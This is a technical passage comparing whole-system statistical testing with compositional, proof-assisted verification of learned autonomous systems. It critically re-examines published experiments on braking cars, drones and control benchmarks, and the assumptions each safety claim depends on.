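Dividing the tests evenly among components is often wasteful too. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) compares an even division with VERACITY, a method that adjusts each component's share of the tests as results come in. Over 33 simulated scenarios for one software system, VERACITY needed a median of 1,988 fewer tests at 90% confidence and 25,957 fewer at 95%.

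### When composition can need less data

Component data might be cheaper to collect than full episodes, a difference the nesting argument omits because it takes both counts from the same episodes. For instance, recordings of earlier drives can be reused if they include the true distance to the obstacle. For the network that exceeds its tolerance in 0.05% of episodes, the compositional test needed nearly six times as many episodes as the direct one, so using recordings would save money only if each cost less than about a sixth as much as an episode. If a network exceeds its tolerance more often than the claim permits, cheaper recordings do not help.

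The saving would be larger if single images could replace episodes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) studies a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The target is to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 14,978 approaches without a miss. But the system examines 12 images of each sign and gives a warning if its network finds the sign in at least six. If misses in different images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 12.4% of single images and still meet the target.

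That is far easier to test, since a sample of 550 independent images with 55 misses would be enough at 95% confidence. Pai's figure is 26,393 images because he uses Hoeffding's inequality, a narrow tolerance and a stricter confidence level.

However, the images of one sign resemble each other. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images. The miss rate for single images rises only from 10% to about 10.1%, but the system misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the permitted number. Pai accepts the independence assumption for setting a requirement on the network but rejects it for verifying that the system meets its target. The saving therefore depends on an assumption that is false for a camera. Interval models that ignore runs of errors gain their advantage in the same way.

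#### Failures that nobody can run or observe

On a test track, a safety driver may take over to prevent a possible collision, and then we can't know whether the car would have stopped by itself. The cautious solution is to count every takeover as a failure. If the driver takes over in 12 of 1,000 episodes, the direct bound is 1.9%, which is looser than the 1.4% bound from 8 exceedances.

But a takeover also cuts short the record of errors. If the driver takes over at 11 m, the record could miss the episode's only large error, which would have come at 10.5 m. The driver can avoid this by making the whole approach by hand while the network runs in the background, provided that the network's errors are the same as when it controls the car. The advantage therefore holds for dangerous physical tests but disappears in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

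#### One data set for many requirements

A company might want to use one perception network in ten car models with different brakes. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1%, whole-system sampling needs 2,995 episodes without a failure, or 29,950 for all ten models. For 95% confidence that all ten claims are true, it needs 52,960. If the network's errors do not change from one model to another, the compositional approach needs 2,995 episodes in total, with no error larger than the smallest of the ten tolerances. The model with the worst brakes determines that tolerance, so one model can eliminate the saving by making the tolerance too small for the network to meet.

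If all ten requirements apply to the same car, the engineer can count an episode as a failure when it violates any of them. Then 2,995 episodes without a failure support all ten, so the number of requirements alone is not a reason to prefer composition.

Whole-system sampling can also reuse data. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) built seven simulated driving scenarios from four pieces of road: a straight segment, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They ran the complete system 1,000 times on each piece and used those 4,000 short runs for all seven scenarios. Testing each scenario separately took 7,000 longer runs.

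The method joins the pieces by weighting each run by how likely its starting state is after the previous piece. This works only if the states in which cars leave one piece overlap with the states in which they enter the next. The method gives an estimate without a confidence bound. Its benefit comes from reuse, since it was about as accurate as direct testing when reuse gave no advantage in the number of runs.

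### Proving part of the problem

A proof saves the most data when it removes cases from the test altogether. Suppose the engineer proves that the car never fails under certain starting conditions, and that these make up a known share w of all episodes. All failures then occur in the remaining share, so

p = (1 − w) × q

where q is the failure probability in the unproved cases. If w = 90%, the claim p ≤ 0.1% requires only q ≤ 1%. The engineer draws test episodes from the unproved cases alone and needs 299 clean ones instead of 2,995.

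Running fewer episodes does not make the test harder to pass, because the proof removes only episodes whose outcome the engineer already knew. A car with a true failure probability of 0.01% has q = 0.1%, and its chance of completing 299 of the remaining episodes without a failure is 74%, the same as for 2,995 ordinary ones.

The saving depends on w, so proving half of the cases safe only halves the number of tests. The engineer must also know or estimate w. If 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn starting conditions fall in the proved part, the unproved share could be as high as 12%. Allowing for that, and dividing the permitted error equally between the two estimates, raises the required number of clean episodes from 299 to 442.

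Vin and colleagues' tool avoids this problem. It draws starting conditions from the full range, counts those in the proved part as passes without running them, and simulates the rest. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the whole sample, so the engineer doesn't need to know w. For the 0.1% claim, the engineer would draw 2,995 starting conditions and run about 300 of them. The only requirement is that the engineer can tell from the starting conditions whether the proof applies, which is possible if that depends on the weather, for example.

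For a camera-based system, the proof has to hold whatever the network does. If the proof relied on an error bound that holds with 99% probability, the proved part would still contain failures, and the engineer would have to add them to the total. Vin and colleagues meet this condition in their braking study by taking the median of the distances measured by a camera, a radar and a laser. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's accuracy in clear air. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate even if the camera's network is completely wrong, because two of the three readings are close to the true distance. The tests can then concentrate on narrow vehicles, rain and snow.

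The combination of proof and random testing predates its use on learned systems. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* applies it to programs in which some inputs have a known distribution and others are known only to lie within an interval. The braking car is such a case if its engineers know how often each speed occurs but know only a range for the road's grip. Sampling alone cannot handle the grip without a known distribution, but a proof can cover the grip's whole range in each sampled episode.

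*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software, a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens for about one input in 175. One call to an automated solver proves that the monitor is safe on all smaller inputs, which make up 99.43% of cases. Showing that it fails on at most 0.1% of inputs would then take 16 runs without a failure on the larger inputs, instead of 2,995 on all inputs. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in particular regions, the paper's method needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than plain sampling. The method requires exact knowledge of how often each input occurs, which is easier to obtain for a program that reads a few integers than for a car that reads images.

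## Experiments that compare the approaches directly

On the same episodes, counting failures always gives a bound at least as tight as counting large errors does. Yet in two published experiments, proving part of the system reportedly did better than testing the complete system. In both, the size of the advantage depends heavily on the alternative the researchers chose for comparison.

### Imitating an image-based controller

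Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, studied networks that turn a camera image directly into a command. These networks produce no distance estimate to compare with the truth, so the researchers trained a second, much smaller network to imitate the first using the true state instead of the image. Existing tools can verify the small network, and the analyst then only has to bound how far the two networks differ.

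The image-based network, or teacher, has at least ten convolutional layers and takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture and a velocity as input. The imitator, or student, has two layers of 20 neurons. To get training data, the researchers run the teacher from random starting states and record the true state and the command at every step.

The student has to match these commands and also be smooth, because reachability software overestimates less when a small change in the state can change the command only slightly. The largest ratio between the two changes is the network's Lipschitz constant. At each training step, the algorithm computes one direction that reduces the imitation error and another that reduces the Lipschitz constant. If the directions broadly agree, it moves midway between them. If they conflict, it follows the first direction but removes the part that would raise the constant. Where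 a single student imitates the teacher badly, the researchers divide up the starting states and train a student for each part.

They tried two ways of bounding the remaining difference:

- For the trajectory bound, they run the teacher and the student from the same starting state and score the largest distance between the two systems at any time step. They compute the student's reachable sets and widen each one by the conformal bound on this score.
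- For the action bound, they score the largest difference between the two networks' commands. The reachability software then widens the range of possible commands by that amount at every step.

The action bound gives much larger sets because its effects build up from step to step, as those of a perception error bound do. In a real episode many of the differences cancel out, and the trajectory bound reflects only the differences that remain. If the teacher's episodes came from a real vehicle, the trajectory bound would also cover errors in the equations of motion. But it needs complete episodes of the whole system, as whole-system sampling does.

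#### Results on three simulated tasks

The tasks were an inverted pendulum, Mountain Car and a cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. A starting state counts as safe if the system ends in its goal region, for example with the pendulum nearly upright after 30 steps. The researchers divided the starting states into small cells and asked whether every state in each cell is safe.

The experiment compared the paper's method with conformal prediction alone, applied to the complete system without any model. Both methods used 60 episodes for each larger region of starting states. With 60 scores and α = 5%, the conformal bound is the 58th smallest score.

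The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of a method's "safe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of safe cells that the method labels safe. The table gives the results with four students.

| Task and method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, conformal prediction alone | 65.6% | 99.98% | 0.79 |
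| Pendulum, trajectory bound | 79.4% | 99.85% | 0.88 |
| Pendulum, action bound | 40.5% | 99.97% | 0.58 |
| Mountain Car, conformal prediction alone | 46.9% | 99.2% | 0.64 |
| Mountain Car, trajectory bound | 72.1% | 97.9% | 0.83 |
| Mountain Car, action bound | 12.6% | 91.3% | 0.22 |

On the cart-pole, the best F1 score was 0.85, against 0.80 for conformal prediction alone.

F1 is an odd choice for evaluating a safety method because it weights missing a safe cell and approving an unsafe one equally. On Mountain Car, the trajectory method approved 1.3% of the unsafe cells, while the baseline approved only 0.3%. An engineer who cares mainly about false approvals would prefer the baseline there, despite its lower F1 score.

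The results also depend on having several students. With only one, the trajectory method's reported precision on the pendulum fell to 63%, though the other rates reported for this case imply about 87%. Both figures are below the 95% that Geng, Baldauf and colleagues wanted. Setting α to 5% limits how often a new episode strays further from the student than the bound allows. It doesn't guarantee 95% precision, because exceeding the bound is a different event from a wrong verdict.

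The true answers also came from simulation. The researchers ran ten episodes from each cell and called the cell safe if all ten succeeded. For the pendulum's 40,000 cells, that makes 400,000 episodes, about a hundred times as many as either method received. With only ten episodes per cell, a cell where a tenth of the states are unsafe still has a 35% chance of being called safe.

#### One verdict for 625 cells

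*Bridging Dimensions* does not specify how the baseline reaches its verdicts. Each of the pendulum's 64 regions contains 625 cells. The baseline has 60 outcomes from each region and no equations of motion, so it has little basis for distinguishing the cells within a region and presumably gives them all the same verdict. The published rates are consistent with this, since they imply that the baseline approved about 9,400 cells, almost exactly the number in 15 whole regions.

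The reachability analysis, by contrast, classifies each cell separately. Where the border between safe and unsafe states runs through a region, the analysis can label the cells on the safe side as safe, while the baseline has to label the whole region unsafe. This would explain why the baseline was almost never wrong but missed a third of the safe cells.

The experiment therefore shows that knowing the equations of motion helps an engineer map which starting states are safe. This is useful, but bounding how often the system fails is a different task. Even for mapping, Fan and colleagues' method is a stronger statistical baseline. It predicts an episode's safety margin from its starting conditions, so it can also distinguish between states in the same region.

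The baseline also worked with less data than it seems. The reported totals, 3,840 episodes for the pendulum and 4,320 for Mountain Car, cover only the episodes used for the bounds, not the students' separate training data. In yuanggeng's *High-dimensional reachability toolbox*, the paper's published code, an example command generates 10,000 training items of 60 steps each for part of Mountain Car's starting range. If each item is an episode, that is more than twice the reported total. With those episodes added, the baseline could have used about 240 regions instead of 72, at the same 60 episodes per region, and followed the border more closely.

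The paper reports a total of 76,800 episodes for the cart-pole, but 625 regions at 60 episodes each would need only 37,500. A total of 76,800 would match 1,280 regions. For Mountain Car, the cell sizes in the paper imply 1,400 cells, but the text gives 14,000. Neither discrepancy shows that the F1 scores are wrong, but the cart-pole comparison can't be used to work out how much sampling each region required.

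The cart-pole also shows how quickly the amount of data this method needs grows with the number of state variables. The cart-pole has four, and dividing each into five intervals gives 625 regions. A system with six variables would have 15,625 regions at the same resolution and need 937,500 episodes.

#### What the bound covers

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues state that, with 95% probability, the widened sets contain every trajectory of the image-based system that starts in a region. But like other regional bounds, the guarantee holds only on average over the region, so the method could still approve a cell in which every state's trajectory leaves the sets.

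Their training procedure can also make the bounds too small. If a region's bound exceeds a threshold, the procedure retrains the student or splits the region and computes a new bound. Because it recomputes only large bounds, it tends to keep calibration sets that happened to give small bounds. A final calibration on fresh episodes, with the students and regions fixed, would remove this bias.

### How ScenicProver combines evidence

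Vin and colleagues compared the approaches by giving each eight hours of computing time for simulation. In their tool, ScenicProver, an episode in which a contract's assumption is false counts as satisfying the contract.

The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. It can simulate a fixed number of episodes and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. It can check a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and then sets the probability to 1. Or the user can simply assume that the contract holds with a stated probability and confidence. The braking study uses all three:

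| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The distance estimate is within 0.1 m of the truth | Simulation, partly replaced by proof and assumed sensor accuracy |
| The speed reading is exact | Assumed |
| The controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is too small | Lean proof |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumed, with probability 99% at 99.9% confidence |

Another Lean proof shows that these contracts together keep the car more than 5 m from the car ahead. Vin and colleagues had to write it by hand because it involves products and rounding, and no algorithm can prove or disprove every statement in that kind of arithmetic.

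#### The combination rules

Because the permitted failure probabilities of two contracts add, contracts that hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂ hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

If the evidence for the two bounds is independent, their confidence levels c₁ and c₂ multiply, so the combined bound holds with confidence c₁c₂. For the braking system tested without any skipping, the perception bound was 92.55% and the assumed braking bound was 99%, each at 99.9% confidence. The combined bound is 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%, at 99.8% confidence.

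Independence hardly matters at such high confidence levels. Without it, the union bound would give 99.8% instead of 99.8001%.

The sum rule gives an unnecessarily low probability when two contracts cover different situations. For example, the perception contract can be split into one contract for scenes where the radar and laser makers guarantee accuracy and another for all other scenes. The first holds with probability 1 if those guarantees are true, and simulation gave 93.34% for the second. The sum rule would give 93.34% for both together, as if every scene fell under the second contract.

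Vin and colleagues therefore introduce an operator called weak merge, which requires only that the contract for the current situation holds. If a share w of scenes falls under the first contract, the combined probability is at least

w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

With w = 34%, this gives 95.6%. In practice, the tool does not need w, because it counts the covered scenes as passes without simulating them and computes a single Clopper–Pearson bound. That bound was 95.59%.

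### The braking result

After eight hours, ScenicProver's bound on the probability that the car keeps its distance was 94.59% with skipping and 91.55% without. The counts behind these figures, which leave out scenes that the tool rejected, show where the difference came from:

| | Without skipping | With skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Scenes simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
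| Perception failures | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Skipping scenes saves simulation time, which allows a larger sample and so narrows the gap between the observed rate and the bound. It should not change the observed rate, because simulating the skipped scenes would have produced the same passes if they really are free of failures. At the first run's failure rate, a sample of 5,519 scenes instead of 3,594 would have raised the perception bound only from 92.55% to about 92.8%, so the time saved accounts for about 0.3 of the 3 percentage points. The rest comes from the lower failure rate in the second run.

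That lower rate is hard to explain. If no failures occur in the skipped third of scenes, all 220 failures in the first run must have come from the other two-thirds, where the failure rate would be about 9.3%. The second run simulated only scenes like those two-thirds, and its failure rate was 5.4%. With thousands of scenes in each run, the gap is more than five standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

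Either the two runs differed in something besides whether scenes were skipped, or the simulated sensors also failed in conditions where the tool assumed they were accurate. If the sensors did fail there, the tool counted failing scenes as passes and the 94.59% bound is too high. Running the skipped scenes would show which explanation is right, and it would take little computation because there were only about 2,000 of them.

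The same doubt applies to Vin and colleagues' claim that 15 minutes of testing with skipping gave a stronger result than eight hours without it. Skipping a third of the scenes makes testing about one and a half times as fast, so skipping alone cannot make it 32 times as fast.

#### Proof or assumption

The Lean proof about perception shows only that the median of the three distance readings is accurate if two of them are. It does not show that any reading is accurate, so the tool cannot skip any scenes based on this proof alone. The tool also relies on the assumed guarantees for the radar and the laser. Without them, the compositional bound would be no better than ordinary testing provides.

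The proof is still necessary because the guarantees cover individual sensors, while the contract covers their combined estimate. But the tool's entire gain over testing in this study depends on trusting the sensor makers' guarantees. A company without good evidence for such guarantees should not expect the same gain from writing proofs.

#### The missing crash count

For the braking car, the run without skipping counted distance errors above 0.1 m, whether or not the car came too close to the one ahead, and the final figure includes the 1% allowance for the brakes. Whole-system sampling would have counted only the episodes in which the gap shrank to 5 m or less. Vin and colleagues' description of the run as testing the system as a monolith, or as one piece, is therefore not quite accurate for the car.

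That count could easily have given the best bound. With the same 3,594 episodes and 99.8% confidence, a direct test would give a bound of at least 94.59% if there were up to about 155 such episodes, and 99.83% if there were none. The published counts do not include this number, although the simulator would have produced it without any extra simulation.

In both versions of the test, the camera represented the learned component, but it was a formula that added a little random noise to the true distance rather than a neural network. The study shows that the tool can handle a black box, but not how well the method works with the errors of a real network, which occur several in a row and depend on the scene.

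### The drone result

The second case study is a better comparison because its baseline tests the complete system against the actual requirement. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer whenever it is far enough away.

The drone has two position sensors, satellite navigation and a camera-based motion tracker. As in the braking study, both are represented by formulas that add errors to the true position. Vin and colleagues assume that satellite navigation is accurate to 0.3 m when reception is good, and that the camera-based tracker is equally accurate in wind of at most 6 m/s. They also assume that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind. Lean proofs show that the requirement holds in every scene that meets all these conditions, or 53% of scenes.

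| | Whole-system sampling | With skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes counted | 1,752 | 3,718 |
| Scenes simulated | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Skipping more than doubled the number of scenes counted and halved the upper bound on the failure probability, from 0.39% to 0.19%. No scene failed in either run, so the larger count explains the entire difference. The partial-proof calculation predicts this halving for a proof that covers about half of the cases.

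Again, all of the gain depends on the assumed guarantees. The 1,738 simulated scenes alone give 99.60%, almost the same as the baseline. But in this case the baseline provides some support for the assumptions. About 930 of its episodes should have fallen within the rated conditions, and none failed. Those episodes alone show with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%.

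The saving in computing time was moderate. A simulation took about 16 seconds, so whole-system sampling would have needed 17 hours instead of eight to reach 99.81%, but it would have required no assumptions about the sensors. Few companies would write formal proofs by hand to save nine hours of computing.

However, proofs are becoming quicker to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking proofs themselves. For the drone, which they consider similarly complex, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it, and ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts, so a faulty proof would not get through. If proofs take this little time, even saving nine hours can be worthwhile, and the main task becomes finding evidence for the assumptions.

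### Splitting the road instead of the car

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which both methods sampled the whole system. The experiment divided the road into sections but did not divide the car into components. It included no proof about the controller and no error bound for any component, although it is sometimes taken as support for composition.

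In the simulation, one car follows another to an intersection, where the leader turns left, turns right or drives straight on with equal probability. The follower uses camera images to keep a distance of 5 to 15 m. A box in one of nine colours stands after the intersection, and a black box can confuse the follower's image processing. The requirement is Markovian, meaning that the cars' current positions are enough to tell whether they are violating it. An episode therefore satisfies the requirement exactly when each of its pieces does.

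The method simulates the approach to the intersection many times and stores the cars' positions and directions on arrival. It then starts the simulations of the three exits from these stored states. To estimate the success rate for the whole road, it multiplies the rate for the approach by the average rate for the exits.

| | In pieces | Whole road |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs | 383 | 639 |
| Average steps per run | 778 | 1,796 |
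| Total steps | 298,000 | 1,148,000 |
| Estimated success rate | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The piecewise method needed 3.85 times fewer simulator steps, and 4.18 times fewer when the starting conditions were chosen to be more evenly spread.

The two estimates are not equally precise, however. Yalcinkaya and colleagues stopped each method when the cars' average end positions had settled, which is a poor guide to the precision of the success rate. From the published counts, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points when the road is tested in pieces and 1.3 when it is tested whole. Testing the whole road would have needed only about 250 runs to reach a standard error of 2.1 points, so at equal precision the saving shrinks from 3.85-fold to about 1.5-fold.

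A second test added two possible road sections before the approach, one with a wall across half the road and one with oil barrels, and limited each method to 100 runs per simulation task. The whole-road method reached the limit before its end positions had settled. The piecewise method gave an estimate of 0.73 and the whole-road method 0.69, or 0.66 and 0.61 with more even starting conditions. Changing how the starting conditions were chosen moved the result more than changing the method did. One piece had a success rate of 1.00 based on only eight runs, which would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

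This method is more useful for diagnosis. It showed that the half-blocked road, where the success rate was 0.63 or 0.55, caused most of the failures, while a test of the whole road returns just one number. The method gives no confidence bound for the combined estimate, and neither does the later work of Pomalapally and colleagues.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments took one system with a real neural network, applied both approaches to the same episodes and reported two bounds on the failure probability at the same confidence level. *Bridging Dimensions* compared maps of safe starting states, and the braking study compared two ways of bounding perception errors. The drone study did compare bounds on the failure probability, but without a neural network.

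The experiment would not be difficult. An engineer would set the error limits and complete the safety proof using one set of data, then run new episodes and record whether any error exceeded its limit and whether the system failed in each episode. The two counts would give the two bounds. Geng, Waite and colleagues had 2,000 test episodes for each of their vehicles, but used them to check the error bounds and compared their method only with another conformal method.

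A fair comparison would also have to convert all the time and data each method uses to a common unit. Vin and colleagues gave both methods the same simulation time but did not count the time spent on proofs. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues gave both methods the same calibration episodes but did not count the students' training data or, for the pendulum, 40,000 runs of the reachability software.

The experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. The braking system broke its perception contract in about 6% of scenes, and the cars in the road experiment violated their requirement in about 10% of episodes. The drone study had the most demanding bound, 0.19%, but this is still 19 times the one in 10,000 that a manufacturer might need to show. All the tests took place in simulation. No one retrained a network and measured how much of the evidence still applied, although Vin and colleagues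 give the ability to reuse evidence as one of the main reasons for composition.

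## What each safety claim assumes and how openly it says so

Both bounds for the braking car, the one from collisions and the one from large overestimates, depend on assumptions, and the compositional claim depends on more of them.

### The two claims in full

The whole-system claim is that, with 95% confidence, a new episode will end in a collision with probability at most 0.47%, provided that:

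- the 1,000 episodes are independent and come from the deployment distribution, meaning the mix of speeds, roads, weather and obstacles that the car will meet in use
- the simulator or test track produces collisions as often as the road would under the same conditions
- the engineer recorded every collision
- the engineer chose the number of episodes in advance or used a sequential method
- the car in use has the network, controller and brakes that the engineer tested.

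The compositional claim is that, with 95% confidence, this probability is at most 1.4%. It also needs independent episodes from the deployment distribution, a number of episodes chosen in advance, and the same network and controller. If the images come from a simulator, they must cause the same errors as real ones. In addition:

- the car approaches at no more than 10 m/s, and its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² as soon as the controller applies them
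- the engineer knew the true distance at every recorded moment
- the network affects the car only through its distance estimate
- the controller receives new estimates continuously
- the safety proof contains no mistakes, and neither does any software that produced it.

Even the condition on the distance estimate can fail. If the network misses the obstacle entirely, it gives no estimate, so there is no error to record. The engineer has to count such an episode as a large overestimate of the distance, or the error model will omit the most dangerous failure.

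Estimates also don't arrive continuously. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, give seven numbered assumptions for a conformal safety claim about a system that avoids obstacles using an estimated state. One limits how fast the error can grow between samples, to a rate of at most L times the current error plus a constant w. If the error is at most r at one sample, then after a time Δt it is at most

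r e^(LΔt) + (w/L)(e^(LΔt) − 1)

which becomes r + wΔt when L is zero. For the braking car, L is zero and w is 10 m/s, which gives the 0.5 m of tolerance lost between images. Jahanshahi and Chen also state that their method works only where the true state is available during calibration.

### Can a simulator stand in for the road?

Let d be the probability that an episode would end in a collision on the road but safely in the simulator. The collision probability on the road is then at most the collision probability in the simulator plus d, so a claim that it is at most 0.1% on the road requires d to be well below 0.1%.

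An engineer could measure d by repeating road tests in the simulator and comparing the outcomes, but this would still require many road tests when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that d is at most 0.1% would take 2,995 pairs of tests in which the simulator never missed a collision. The same number of road tests without a collision would show directly, with no simulator, that the collision rate is at most 0.1% at the same confidence.

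The alternative is to check the simulator's parts. Composition has an advantage here because the engineer can test the brakes and the camera separately. Part tests have statistical limits too. If the brakes reach 5 m/s² in all 59 test stops, this shows only that they do so at least 95% of the time. A physical margin helps more, because brakes that deliver about 7 m/s² in every test are much less likely to fall below 5 m/s² than brakes that deliver 5.1.

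### One controller's errors

An error bound covers only the states that the car visited during calibration, and the controller determines which states those are. Suppose the engineer calibrates with a cautious controller that brakes at 25 m. The car stops about 15 m from the obstacle, so if its errors stay within 2 m, no calibration image shows the obstacle from closer than 13 m. If the engineer then lowers the braking threshold to 12 m so that the car doesn't brake too early, the car's safety depends on images from distances that it never reached during calibration.

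*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. The paper studies errors in a model of the dynamics rather than in perception, but the same circular dependence arises. The controller depends on the error bound, which depends on the errors in the episodes the controller produces.

In their example, the state is a number x that must not fall below zero, and each episode starts with x between 0 and 1. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the command u, but the actual rate is −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x instead of raising it. Suppose the calibration controller always gives the command −1 and each episode lasts one time unit. Then x only rises, so every episode is safe. For α = 5%, the bound on the model's error is 6.3.

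A new controller uses this bound to keep x above zero. With a typical setting, it gives a command of at least 6.3 − x, which would be safe if the error stayed within the bound. The real system moves the other way, and every episode leaves the safe region within 0.2 time units. When x reaches zero, the model's error is at least 12.6, twice the bound.

This is an extreme case, since few engineers would use a model that gets the direction of a command wrong. But the failure rate rose from 0% to 100% with no mistake in the calibration.

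Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the controller in steps and collecting new calibration episodes after each one. They also enlarge the bound in advance by the most that a step could add to an episode's largest error. Calculating that amount requires a limit on how strongly the system's path and the errors respond to the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes alternatives, such as reweighting old episodes by how likely they are under the new controller, or adjusting the bound during operation. The online method it describes controls only the long-run average rate of errors, so it gives little assurance about any particular emergency stop.

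Whole-system sampling has the same restriction, because a collision count applies only to the controller that was tested. Nobody would expect an old count to cover a new controller, but the restriction is easier to miss with an error bound, which looks like a property of the network alone.

### Why labelled images are not enough

A company may already own 100,000 photographs of obstacles with known distances, which cost far less than test drives. Suppose the network's error exceeds 2 m in 0.1% of them. If an approach contains 100 images, the share of approaches with at least one such error could be from 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much the errors cluster in the same approaches. This range is correct only if the photographs show the same mix of distances, speeds and lighting as the approaches. In a closed loop, the mix also depends on the network's own errors, since an overestimate delays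 braking and brings the car closer to the obstacle.

Using the photographs therefore requires a further argument about how errors vary between states:

- *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the inputs into small regions and assumes that the distribution of errors within each region stays nearly the same under a new controller.
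- *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually with distance from the calibration data. The loss of coverage is then at most 2ε times a weighted average of the distances, where ε is the rate of change. If ε is 1% per metre and the average distance is 3 m, coverage can fall by up to 6 percentage points.
- *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) keeps the planner inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. It still assumes that closed-loop errors are exchangeable with calibration errors, and supports this by collecting data from episodes with random starting points and goals.

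The assumption of gradual change is the hardest to defend for a camera. Nobody can measure ε where there are no data, and a network's error can jump when a low sun enters the image.

### The dispute over transparency

Supporters of composition argue that its longer list of conditions is a strength. Vin and colleagues want engineers to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each piece of evidence clearly to regulators and other stakeholders. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing a contract for each learned component that covers conditions such as sensor quality, delays and operating conditions. A company can then make someone responsible for each condition. The brake supplier, for example, could be responsible for the deceleration.

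The proof also shows how much each condition matters. For the braking car, the error tolerance is

e* = 12 − v²/2a − vΔt

where v is the speed, a the deceleration and Δt the time between estimates. Weaker brakes cost 1.1 m of tolerance in the earlier example and the delay between images 0.5 m, but a small increase in speed costs more. At 11 m/s the car needs 12.1 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even with perfect estimates. An engineer can learn from this formula that speed deserves more attention than the camera's frame rate. A collision count of 1 in 1,000 contains no such information.

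The argument for sampling is that each added condition is another way for the claim to be false. Writing a condition down doesn't make it true, and Zheng and colleagues accept that a guarantee for one component is meaningful only if someone shows that its assumptions about the environment hold. When the engineer tests the real car, the collision count includes the effects of the brakes, the delays and the obstacles the network misses, whether or not anyone thought of them.

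The list of assumptions for sampling is short, but the one about the deployment distribution covers speeds, road grip, weather, dirt on the lens and the behaviour of other drivers. Nobody can check it completely because it concerns the future. The compositional claim depends on this assumption just as much, so its longer list can look complete when it is not.

### Three ways to be wrong

#### Fog that is absent from the data

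Suppose none of the test episodes had fog, but 1% of future ones will. An engineer who knows nothing about how the car behaves in fog must assume that every foggy episode ends in a collision. The whole-system bound then rises from 0.47% to about 1.5%, and the compositional bound from 1.4% to 2.4%.

The engineer would not have learned about the fog from either list of conditions. Once someone asks about fog, composition narrows the question to the distance estimate, because fog can cause a collision only through that estimate if the brakes still work as assumed. The engineer could also limit the compositional claim to visibility above 200 m and have the car check visibility. But the whole-system claim can have the same limit if the engineer recorded the visibility in each episode, so composition has only a small advantage here.

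#### Wrong brake dynamics

If the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², the tolerance is 0.9 m. The compositional claim is then no longer valid, because it counted only errors above 2 m. A whole-system claim from track tests still holds.

If the simulator is programmed with 5 m/s² but the car manages only 4.5 m/s², both claims fail. The compositional claim states the 5 m/s² figure, so a mechanic who measures 4.5 m/s² knows that the claim no longer applies. The engineer can then correct the bound without more driving by counting the episodes with errors above 0.9 m. If there are 30, the new bound is about 4%. In the whole-system claim, the figure appears only in the simulator's settings, and correcting it means running all the episodes again.

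#### A mislabelled distance

If the laser that measures the true distance sits 1 m behind the front bumper and nobody corrects for this, every recorded distance is 1 m too long, and an overestimate of 3 m looks like one of 2 m. If the engineer also used the laser to label the training images, the network learns the same offset and its errors look smaller than they are.

The collision count is unaffected because detecting a collision doesn't require a laser. However, the count will be too low if light contacts go unnoticed. If the engineer misses each collision with probability 20%, the bound rises from 0.47% to 0.59%. This is a modest change compared with the effect of an unnoticed one-metre error when the tolerance is two metres.

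On a test track, the safety claim from sampling still holds under two of the three failures, while the claim from composition holds under none. Composition makes the wrong brakes easier to find and repair, but it also makes the safety claim depend on the distance labels.

Recording errors and collisions in the same episodes helps check the proof's conditions. A collision in an episode whose recorded errors all stayed within 2 m contradicts the proof, so the brakes, the labels or something else must be wrong. With one collision in 1,000 episodes, this check will rarely detect anything, and measuring the deceleration in each of the roughly 1,000 stops is far more informative.

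### Monitoring assumptions on the road

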